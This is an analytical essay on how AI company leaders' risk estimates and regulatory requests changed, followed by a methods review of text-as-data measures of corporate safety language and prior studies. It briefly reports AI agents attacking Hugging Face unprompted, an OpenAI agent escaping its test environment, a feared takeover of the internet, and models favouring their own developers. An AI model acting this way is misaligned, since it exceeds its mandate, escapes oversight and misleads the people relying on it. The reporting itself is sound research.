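### Amodei's steady estimate and changing requests

Unlike most of the leaders, Amodei has given numerical estimates of the risk. In a 2023 podcast interview, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". He described the outcome differently each time, but there is no sign that he became less worried.

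Dario Amodei's policy requests changed much more than his estimate of the risk. In July 2023 he asked the Senate to require safety tests before release. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about AI's benefits, he wanted democracies to secure a lead in AI and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which is mostly about risks, he proposed starting with laws that would require companies to be transparent. The proposals' chances of passing and the subject of each essay probably explain part of the difference.

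He asked for much more in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for a slower pace of improvement in AI capabilities and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

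- Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused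 by a lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. These proposals go well beyond Anthropic's submission of March 2025, which asked for compulsory tests only if evidence showed a critical risk.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". This is compatible with a 25% chance of disaster, because that figure accounts for the chance that people choose badly.

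Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei is asking for too little given the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and an attempt to negotiate an international deal. They disagree largely because they differ on how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence.

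### Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg

Hassabis has warned of extinction but avoids estimating its probability. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he called the risk non-zero but said a number would imply precision that nobody has. He said of Amodei's September plan that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). His response supports a slower pace in principle but does not commit Google to any of the plan's three steps.

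Musk's statements are the hardest to reconcile with his conduct. In March 2023 he signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Four months later he unveiled xAI, a company to train such models. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%, but said the likely benefits outweighed the risk. He too backed Amodei's plan in September 2026, two months after xAI received an F in the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

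Zuckerberg has taken a different position from the other leaders, and his has changed less than any of theirs. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) he acknowledged that the technology would raise new safety concerns, but treated them as something for Meta to manage. When the other leaders endorsed a coordinated slowdown in 2026, he replied that each company had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he pointed to companies' "significant liability" for harm. He also said that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safe, and that "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

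He is right that his rivals' position has a weakness, since a company that believes its next model is dangerous can always delay it. But his argument about liability is weak for catastrophes. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent harm that would cost many times its value. Amodei thinks liability should supplement regulation because neither is enough alone.

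Zuckerberg shares one of Amodei's concerns. He wrote that companies should devote most of their computing power to serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement", which is the process of AI building better AI. Amodei asks for a law, but Zuckerberg does not ask for one.

### The October 2025 call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that, unlike the 2023 statement, proposed a policy. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed both statements. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg did not sign the 2025 statement.

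Altman, Amodei and Hassabis may still have believed the 2023 statement when they did not sign the 2025 one. Signing in 2023 placed no limits on their companies, while the ban proposed in 2025 would have stopped them building what several of them had publicly set out to build. A person could also accept the danger and reject the ban, for instance because other countries might ignore it. The missing signatures show that a company leader's agreement about extinction risk is very weak evidence of which policies the leader will accept.

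### The November 2026 proposal for capability limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents keeping people in control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

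Both men had signed the May 2023 post, so the two texts are a fairly good test of how OpenAI's request changed.

| Field | May 2023 post | November 2026 post |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Any project above a threshold | Frontier AI companies |
| What they must do | Accept inspections, audits and tests; possibly limit yearly growth in capability | Show enough safeguards before passing each limit |
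| Is it binding? | Yes, once the authority exists | Only if companies agree |
| What triggers it | A level of capability or computing power | Limits with no stated starting point |
| Who enforces it | An international authority | Not specified |
| Level of government | International | Not specified |

The warning is as strong as in 2023, and OpenAI's 2026 proposal returns to the basic idea of a shared limit, but it no longer includes an inspector. The proposal is mainly addressed to other companies, so it is only partly a policy position, though Altman had asked the UN Security Council in September for countries to adopt shared standards. It would let companies continue until they reached a limit that nobody has yet set, whereas the prohibition called for in 2025 would stop anyone from building superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe.

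OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure, as its chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies could compare models by how well they predict text, and published OpenAI's figures even though doing so would help competitors. A model assigns a probability, p, to each word (or fragment of a word) that comes next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p over the text, and its perplexity is e<sup>loss</sup>, which is lower for better models. If a model gave every correct word a probability of one quarter, its loss would be about 1.39 and its perplexity would be 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words.

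Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought loss was better as a research tool than as a basis for limits. Loss is measured after a model's first stage of training, before the model learns to write code or solve scientific problems through reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect much of what the finished model can do. Kaplan also warned that companies could easily game a limit on loss, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could make a model more capable without changing its score.

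The exchange is more useful than a joint statement of concern because both companies disclosed data they would normally keep secret and Kaplan's objections are specific enough for OpenAI to answer. It does not settle who would check the figures.

### Sincere alarm or positioning

The best evidence that the 2023 warnings were sincere is that Altman and Amodei worried about AI long before they had products to sell. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, notes that both spent the 2010s publicly discussing how to guard against runaway AI. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI safety problems in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

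On the other reading, leaders gave the warnings to improve their companies' position. A company that calls its technology potentially as dangerous as nuclear weapons also tells investors that it is extremely powerful, and the 2023 statement let leaders look responsible without taking on any obligation. Critics add that incumbents may want rules that keep out competitors. Amodei has himself described how a reputation for caution helps a business, writing in his November essay that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it had adopted, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why.

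Karpf (2026) similarly notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown can suit whoever is ahead, but that can't explain why Anthropic signed on to the 2023 warnings while OpenAI was ahead. It also can't easily explain why Hinton and Bengio, who had no frontier company to promote, signed the same statement.

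Both readings are probably partly true. The early writings make it hard to believe that Altman and Amodei made up their fears, but commercial interest may well have influenced when they spoke and what they asked for. Amodei gives another reason for the change in his requests. He now writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from such weak models, and companies would not have known what to do with the extra time. His argument is reasonable, but he wrote it three years later, and it also justifies what Anthropic built in between.

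These companies have so far made only modest sacrifices to back up their warnings. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped its test environment. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised not to use new frontier models to improve their successors for the first 14 days. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the promise to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Even a large sacrifice in 2026 would be weak evidence of what anyone believed in 2023.

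### How quotations can mislead

These leaders have spoken so often that a critic can find a quotation to support almost any story about them. Landymore's (2026) article about OpenAI's November post is titled *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, which suggests that Altman wants AI to slow down. OpenAI does call for limits on superintelligence in the post, but Landymore also quotes its statement that "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI". Either passage alone would misrepresent Altman. For a fair comparison, researchers need to set a rule for choosing texts before reading them, such as including every essay a leader published in a given period.

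Most of the probabilities come from interviews in which the host asked for a number, and the speakers were estimating different events. Musk's 10% or 20% was for the end of humanity, while Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. These figures therefore don't show that Amodei is the more pessimistic of the two. In an essay, a leader can define terms and add conditions, but can also avoid the subject, which an interviewer might not allow.

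These texts also had different audiences. Altman wrote his 2025 essay for readers curious about the future. Amodei published his second essay on pacing weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors, regulators and possible recruits were all reading. It is even harder to judge from quotations how often leaders discuss catastrophic risk. A leader could hold the same fears and want the same law but mention them once a year instead of once a week, and comparing the strongest quotation from each year would not reveal the change.

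## Methods for measuring safety language in company texts

Researchers measure how often and how firmly a company writes about safety by counting words, scoring whole texts or having software label them. These methods are called text-as-data. Each detects a different kind of softening in the language, and each can produce false positives.

### Keyword rates

The simplest method is to choose a word, count it and divide by the length of the text:

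rate = 1,000 × (uses of the keyword) / (total words)

A company that uses "safety" 30 times in 10,000 words has a rate of 3 per 1,000 words. If it uses the word 20 times in 10,000 words two years later, the rate falls to 2, which counts as softening under this method.

Wilfley and colleagues published annual keyword counts for OpenAI's website but did not divide them by total words. Their count for "safe", which includes "safety" and "safely", was 384 in 2023, 687 in 2024 and 322 in 2025. The 2025 figure covers only about seven months because their collection ended in July. At the same pace, a full year would have given 322 × 12/7 = 552 uses, about 20% fewer than in 2024.

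That fall could mean that OpenAI wrote less about safety or that it wrote less about everything. Distinguishing the two requires the total number of words on the website in each period. The 2025 count is 47% of the 2024 count, so if OpenAI published less than 47% as much text in those seven months as in all of 2024, its rate of safety language went up. Suppose it published 500,000 words in 2024, a rate of 1.37 per thousand words. The rate would then have risen to 1.61 if it published 200,000 words by July 2025, but fallen to 1.07 if it published 300,000.

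The counts for other words give a hint about which is more likely.

| Word | 2024 | 2025 to July | Full year at the same pace | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 687 | 322 | 552 | −20% |
| policy | 122 | 57 | 98 | −20% |
| trustworthy | 51 | 24 | 41 | −19% |
| alignment | 40 | 18 | 31 | −23% |
| risk | 386 | 199 | 341 | −12% |
| responsible | 28 | 37 | 63 | +127% |

Counts of four of the six words fell by about a fifth, as we would expect if OpenAI had published a fifth less text with the same vocabulary. The number of news posts that OpenAI tagged "Safety" rose slightly, from 10 in 2024 to 11 by mid-2025. The drop in "safe" is therefore very weak evidence that OpenAI was losing interest in safety.

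Multiplying by 12/7 also assumes that OpenAI publishes at an even pace all year. Anyone who has the articles can avoid this assumption by comparing January to July 2025 with the same months of 2024.

Researchers can also count documents instead of words. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) measured the share of British companies' annual reports that mention AI as a risk. One very long report can't distort this share, but a company that cuts its mentions from fifty to one still counts as mentioning the risk.

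### Log-odds comparison

A researcher who chooses keywords in advance may miss the words that changed most. A log-odds comparison ranks every word by how strongly it distinguishes one set of texts from another, such as companies' 2023 comments from their 2025 comments.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, used Senate speeches about abortion to show why simpler ways of ranking words by party fail. Raw counts made "the" and "of" look Republican, because Republicans had spoken more. Odds ratios favoured rare words. The odds of a Republican saying "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby".

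Their remedy is to divide each difference by its uncertainty. The odds of a word are its count divided by the count of all other words. For sets 1 and 2, the method takes the logarithm of the odds in each set, subtracts one from the other, and divides by the standard error:

δ = ln[(y<sub>1</sub> + a) / (n<sub>1</sub> + A − y<sub>1</sub> − a)] − ln[(y<sub>2</sub> + a) / (n<sub>2</sub> + A − y<sub>2</sub> − a)]

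z = δ / √[1/(y<sub>1</sub> + a) + 1/(y<sub>2</sub> + a)]

Here y is the word's count and n is the total number of words in the set. The researcher adds a few imaginary uses, a, to each word's count so that a word found in only one set doesn't get an infinite score. The sum of these additions over all words is A.

If "safety" appears 60 times in 20,000 words from 2023 and 40 times in 20,000 words from 2025, z is about 2.0 without the additions, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the counts were 6 and 4 in 2,000 words each, the percentage fall would be the same, but z would be only 0.6, and the fall could easily be due to chance.

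If companies softened their positions, words like "licence" and "audit" would rank near the top of the 2023 list. But the formula treats each use of a word as separate evidence, so one document that uses "audit" thirty times can put the word at the top. Recomputing the ranking with each document removed in turn would show whether it depends on any single document.

### Obligation words

Softening can also show up in the verbs. A researcher can count binding words such as "must", "shall" and "required", count permissive ones such as "may", "could" and "consider", and calculate the binding share:

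binding share = binding words / (binding words + permissive words)

If the number of binding verbs in a company's texts falls from 30 out of 40 to 20 out of 40, the binding share falls from 75% to 50%. This share is closer to a measure of policy position than a count of the word "safety" is, because the verbs determine whether a request is compulsory.

Counting modal verbs ignores who must do what. "Developers must test their models" and "States must not burden developers" each add one "must" to the count. The count also combines promises, such as "we will test every model", with forecasts, such as "AI will transform medicine". If software first converts the text to lower case, as is common, the count also includes the month of May as a permissive verb.

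Many programs delete "stop words", very common words assumed to carry little meaning. Standard lists often include "will", "should" and "not", which this method relies on. Monroe and colleagues object to the practice more generally, noting that it would remove "her" from a debate about abortion. Researchers should count obligation words before deleting stop words, and only in sentences that say what a developer has to do.

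### Wordscores and Wordfish

Scaling models use all the words in a text to place it on a line, for instance from support for strict rules to support for none. Political scientists developed them to compare party manifestos.

Wordscores, which Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003), in *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data*, introduced, works in four steps:

1. Choose reference texts whose positions are known, such as a comment that demands licensing (+1) and one that opposes all new AI rules (−1).
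2. For each word, calculate the probability that someone who sees it is reading each reference text. This is the word's frequency in that text divided by the sum of its frequencies in all of them.
3. Score the word by multiplying each reference text's position by that probability and adding the results.
4. Score a new text by averaging the scores of its words, counting a word each time it appears.

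If "licence" appears 30 times per 10,000 words in the first reference text and 10 times per 10,000 in the second, the probability that a given use of the word comes from the first text is 0.75, and the probability that it comes from the second is 0.25. With the first text scored +1 and the second −1, the word's score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = +0.5. A company whose comments went from +0.3 to −0.1 would appear to have softened its position.

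Laver and colleagues insist that the reference texts use the same vocabulary in the same context as the texts to be scored. They found that even manifestos and parliamentary speeches differ too much for one to be used to score the other. The model also ignores any word missing from the reference texts. If the reference texts all came from 2023 and none mentioned preemption, the word would not affect the score of a company's 2025 submission, even if the company demanded preemption throughout.

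Wordfish needs no reference texts. Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, designed it to follow parties from one election to the next. It models the expected count, λ, of word j in text i:

ln λ<sub>ij</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + ψ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub>ω<sub>i</sub>

α adjusts for the length of the text, and ψ for how common the word is. ω is the text's position, and β is how strongly the word's use depends on that position. The software looks for the values that best fit the actual word counts. In *austin*, the manual for a program that runs both models, Lowe says the models rest on "heroic assumptions", including that texts differ along a single dimension and that words occur independently once the text's position is fixed.

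Wordfish places texts along a line, and the researcher has to work out afterwards what the line measures. This is risky for company texts because the biggest difference between the 2023 and 2025 comments may well be that the government asked about audits in 2023 and infrastructure in 2025. Wordfish would then put the 2023 comments at one end and the 2025 comments at the other, and a researcher who expected companies to retreat from regulation could easily mislabel the line "support for regulation".

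Short texts can also make these methods less accurate. *Computers, coders, and voters* (Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues, 2015) compared Wordscores and Wordfish with experts' rankings of Danish and German parties. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order. Wordscores reached 0.8 in both countries. Wordfish reached 0.7 on the German manifestos, which averaged 10,306 words, but only 0.2 on the Danish ones, which averaged 1,232. When the researchers cut the German texts to Danish length, about half of the German advantage disappeared. They attributed the rest to the German manifestos' more ideological language. A 15-page submission to the government is probably longer than the average Danish manifesto and shorter than the average German one, and lawyers tend to remove ideological language.

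### Embeddings and topic clusters

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists, a and b, are is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

An embedding represents a piece of text as a list of numbers. Two embeddings can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Wilfley and colleagues computed embeddings for common two- and three-word phrases from OpenAI's texts. A clustering program grouped phrases with similar embeddings, without being told how many groups to find, and the researchers read and named each group. If OpenAI's safety language softened, the share of phrases in a group about catastrophic risk, for example, would shrink.

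Clusters can separate two meanings of one word, which a keyword count can't do. "Policy" appeared 143 times on OpenAI's website in 2017, more than in any later year. The count reflected OpenAI's research on reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, rather than a preoccupation with government. Phrases like "policy gradient" and "usage policy" can go into different clusters.

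Embeddings capture a text's subject much better than its position. "Congress should require licences" and "Congress should not require licences" can have very similar embeddings because they share a subject, even though they take opposite positions. Clustering texts by their embeddings can show that a company stopped discussing licences, but not that it began to oppose them.

### Language models as coders

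A language model can take the whole sentence into account, including words like "not". The researcher writes a codebook that defines each category with rules and examples, then gives the model the codebook and one passage at a time and asks for a label. For company texts, the labels could be the six fields of an ask, and the researcher would measure softening as a change in those fields from one year to the next.

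Recent language models can code texts about as consistently as people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies and gave the same 100 texts per study to 13 models and three human coders. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other. The models disagreed with each other mostly on texts that the humans also disagreed on. These results may not fully apply to coding six fields of a policy request, which is harder than answering yes or no.

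The reliability of coding depends heavily on the codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for coding how politicians claim credit for European summits. The original coders, who had trained together, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, while independent coders who had only the written codebook reached about 0.43. The original coders had probably settled hard cases in conversation without recording their decisions, so a language model given only the codebook would lack those decisions too.

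A model may also classify text by a category's name, such as "softening", instead of by the definition it was given. Tai and Li test for this by replacing the names with codes such as "L001" and running the task again. If the classifications change a lot, the model was relying on the names. Carvão and colleagues note that commercial models' scores for AI policies vary with the prompt and the model, so researchers should publish both and use the same ones for every year they compare.

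### Validation

To validate an automated measure, researchers have people code a random sample by hand and compare the software's labels with theirs. Precision is the share of the software's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it found. Suppose people find 50 requests for binding rules in a sample and the software labels 60, of which 45 are correct. Precision is 45/60 = 0.75 and recall is 45/50 = 0.90. F1, which combines the two, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.82 here.

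A model can have a good overall score and still fail on one category. Jaworski and Sutton checked their model's labels on 474 hand-coded passages. For passages about AI risk, precision was 0.82 and recall 0.97. The model also labelled 40 passages as describing actual harm from AI, all of them wrongly. They then reviewed by hand every passage in their collection that had this label. One person did the hand-coding and later reviewed only the cases where the model disagreed, so any mistake that both the coder and the model had made went uncorrected.

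Even simple facts can be hard to extract. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find citations in 2,664 public comments on American AI policy. Precision and recall were about 0.8 or higher for the citations, but the model found only 65% of the authors' affiliations. A company's position on licensing may be harder to extract, because it is usually stated less plainly than an author's employer.

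Software used to measure change must be similarly accurate in every year. Suppose a company makes 50 safety requests in 2023 and 50 in 2025, but the software finds 45 of the requests from 2023 and only 30 from 2025 because the vocabulary is new. The measured number would fall by a third even though the actual number had not changed. Researchers should therefore calculate precision and recall separately for each year, and for each company if they have enough text.

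Checking whether several language models agree is easy, but agreement is weak evidence that their coding is correct, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake. Disagreement is more useful, and Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending the texts on which models disagree to human readers, who can then correct the codebook before anyone codes the full collection.

It also helps to try a measure on texts where the answer is known:

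- Take a 2023 submission and change "must" to "may" in ten requests. The measure should register softening.
- Take the same submission and replace "safety" with "security" only where the company gives its reasons. A measure of positions should not move.
- Compare two similar documents that one company published in the same month. The difference is a rough guide to the noise, and a change from 2023 to 2025 that is no bigger means little.

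OpenAI's shift from licensing to a voluntary partnership is a good real-world test for a measure, because the shift is clear from reading the two submissions. A measure that fails to detect this shift shouldn't be trusted on texts that nobody has read.

### Common failures

Negation defeats every method that only counts words. "We support licensing" and "We do not support licensing" both contain the keyword once.

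A company can appear to be retreating from safety when the things it writes about have only been renamed. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A company that praised both institutes in 2023 and again in late 2025 would use the word "safety" less in 2025. Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting synonyms from both years before they start counting.

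Keyword counts can also miss a change, because one word can cover very different dangers. If a company replaced every paragraph about biological weapons with one about parental controls, its concerns would have narrowed greatly, but the word "safety" could still appear at the same rate.

A change in the mix of documents a company publishes can also look like a change in its policy positions. If the company publishes more product announcements but the same number of policy papers, its average rate of safety language will probably fall.

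Very small word counts are an unreliable measure of a company's concern about a topic. "Ethics" appeared once in OpenAI's web articles in 2023 and seven times in 2024, but the article that used it most was about the appointment of a chief compliance officer and used the word only in his former job title at Uber.

The people who write the texts change as well. A new speechwriter may dislike the word "must", and staff may now draft with AI, which Jaworski and Sutton mention as a concern for company reports. Researchers can check for such changes by looking at the same company's writing on an unrelated subject, such as tax or immigration. If "must" became rarer there too, the house style probably changed.

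A newer problem is that the companies under study make many of the best models for classifying text. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own makers than about other companies, but the study found no evidence of this for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (total favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15.

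A model's bias toward its own developer may be smaller when it labels policy requests than when it discusses a scandal, because labelling leaves less room for favourable framing. But even a small bias matters when the question is whether Anthropic softened its policy positions less than OpenAI did. Researchers can use models from several developers and check whether each one rates its own developer more favourably. Removing company names helps, though a model may still recognise a well-known document.

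### A minimal sound design

Grimmer and Stewart (2013), in *Text as Data*, warn that automated methods for political texts are "no substitute for careful thought". The most useful comparison, between the responses of the four companies that answered both requests for comment, doesn't need automated methods. It covers only eight documents, which two people could read in a few days. Software is more useful for hundreds of blog posts or thousands of public comments.

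1. **Paired documents.** Each 2023 text needs a 2025 counterpart of the same type, from the same company and for a similar audience, chosen by a rule fixed in advance.
2. **Rates.** They should divide every count by the number of words, documents or asks, and publish the totals.
3. **Ask-level coding.** Coders should record the six fields of each request, not its vocabulary.
4. **Blind coders.** Someone should remove names, dates and giveaways such as "President Trump", and shuffle the passages. Asking coders afterwards to guess the company and year shows whether the blinding worked.
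5. **A comparison group.** Other firms that answered the same two requests, but don't train frontier models, show how much everyone's answers changed.

Once the asks have labels, a formula from Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, can turn them into a position:

position = ln[(B + 0.5) / (N + 0.5)]

Here, B is the number of requests for binding safety rules, and N is the number of requests for voluntary measures or for fewer rules. A company with B = 8 and N = 2 in 2023 scores 1.22, and if it has B = 3 and N = 7 in 2025, it scores −0.76. Ten extra pages about power lines don't affect the score, but they would dilute any measure that divides by the length of the whole document.

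A study can then subtract the comparison group's change from the frontier companies' change. Suppose binding rules fall from 60% to 30% of frontier companies' safety requests, and from 50% to 35% of other firms'. The frontier companies' share fell by 30 percentage points and the others' by 15, so 15 points of the fall are specific to the frontier companies. The rest may come from the different questions or from the new administration, which affected everyone. But if the new administration made all of these firms give up requests they had really meant, the subtraction removes a real change of position along with the effect of the questions. A study should therefore report both the full 30-point fall and the 15-point difference.

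## What text-analysis studies have found

Researchers have found a steep rise in safety vocabulary on OpenAI's website and growing optimism about technology in essays by some executives. A journalist found almost no mention of safety in four companies' submissions to the White House in March 2025. None of the five analyses covered here compares the same companies' documents from 2023 and 2025. Some follow one company or a few people over time, and the others compare many organisations without tracking how any of them changed.

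### A snapshot of 10,068 comments

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted all 10,068 published comments on the AI Action Plan by type of sender and by outlook on AI, using six "worldviews": accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. A language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave each comment a main and a secondary worldview, and discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the other 9,583, 16 came from "Big Tech", 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society", which included private individuals, universities, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo.

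The team also read 45 submissions closely, including all 16 from Big Tech, a group that excludes xAI. They concluded that the industry wanted American leadership and light regulation but was not unified. They called OpenAI, Meta and Amazon accelerationists, and found that Microsoft and IBM put more emphasis on trust and voluntary standards. Safety advocacy was largely absent, with Anthropic the notable exception. They also report that Meta asked for federal preemption, as OpenAI and Google did.

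These conclusions about the frontier companies are fairly solid because they come from close reading and hardly depend on the language model. But the categories are loose: Carvão and colleagues place Google among the responsible AI advocates for supporting model documentation, and elsewhere among the accelerationists for opposing state laws.

The researchers checked Gemini's labels against those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on about 99% of sender types and 85% of worldviews. High agreement on sender type was likely even by chance, because 97% of the comments they kept came from civil society. If both models used the labels in the final proportions, chance agreement would be about 94.6% and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.81, which is still good.

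The 85% agreement figure is harder to interpret because Carvão and colleagues do not explain whether both of a comment's worldviews had to match, and they apparently measured agreement before rewriting the prompt to reduce errors. They corrected a few mistakes by hand but report no test against a hand-coded sample, so the accuracy of the worldview labels is unknown.

Under the final prompt, the model had to choose "national security hawk" for any comment that emphasised American leadership in international competition, including talk of a global AI race. This instruction could hide requests for safety rules. According to NITRD, the government had asked how to sustain American dominance in AI, so nearly every company had a reason to emphasise American leadership. Anthropic's request for testing, for example, fits the instruction well because Anthropic justified it on national security grounds.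 The secondary label could still record the safety content, but only if no other theme in the comment seemed stronger.

The model also had to choose from the six worldviews, even if a comment fitted none of them. The team took these categories from its own earlier paper and concluded that they worked well for the new comments, but the study's design made that result more likely.

All the comments answered one request, so the study can't show change over time. Someone could run the published prompt on the 2023 comments to NTIA, but the prompt's instruction about the AI race would probably distort the comparison. Companies that asked for the same tests in both years could appear to have moved from safety to national security only because the 2025 request was about competition.

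### What commenters cite

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence in 2,664 public comments from a collection covering 40 federal requests and proposed rules on AI. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments of the same length from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

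This is evidence against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical research, at least through public comments. Tran and colleagues add that the finding conflicts with the industry's own calls for "evidence-based policymaking". Businesses cited themselves in about half of their comments, which was not reliably different from other groups. Across all groups, 38 organisations of several kinds accounted for 55% of self-citations.

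The first page of OpenAI's 2025 submission, for example, has four footnotes. Two rely on OpenAI's own user data or report, and another cites a survey that Samsung commissioned.

The business category covers every kind of company, so the averages may not hold for the six frontier companies. Tran and colleagues also pooled comments from different years and did not record what each citation was meant to support, so their results can't show whether any company changed its position. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Companies may therefore leave some of their legal arguments to the groups that represent them, and a company's own comment may not include all of its arguments.

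### Safety and ethics on OpenAI's website

Wilfley and colleagues come closest to measuring change in a single company. They collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website, dated December 2015 to July 2025, and counted words for 75 concepts. "Safe" and its variants appeared 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024. "Risk" rose from 45 to 203 to 386 over the same years. "Ethics" never appeared more than seven times in a year.

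Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI's count for "safe" rose almost elevenfold and its count for "risk" almost ninefold, while "alignment" fell from 57 to 40. OpenAI probably published more after it released ChatGPT, but that alone would have raised all three counts, so its vocabulary also changed. Some of this change may be relabelling. OpenAI originally tagged a 2023 post, "Planning for AGI and beyond", as "Safety & Alignment", and later changed the tag to "Safety".

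The safety language also became more procedural. In 2019 it included phrases about Safety Gym, an OpenAI research tool. Typical phrases in 2023 and 2024 included "safety risk" and "safety security committee", and those in mid-2025 included "safety check" and "safety testing". These later phrases mostly describe how a company manages its own products, so a company can use them more often while asking for less regulation. OpenAI appears to have done this. Its use of safety words rose by 79% in 2024, and in March 2025 it proposed a voluntary partnership instead of the licensing it had supported in 2023.

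Use of the word "governance" followed a different pattern, falling from 33 instances in 2023 to 18 in 2024 and 5 in the first seven months of 2025. The decline may not reflect a retreat from regulation, because the counts are small and "governance" can also refer to how a company runs itself, which OpenAI had good reason to discuss after its board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023.

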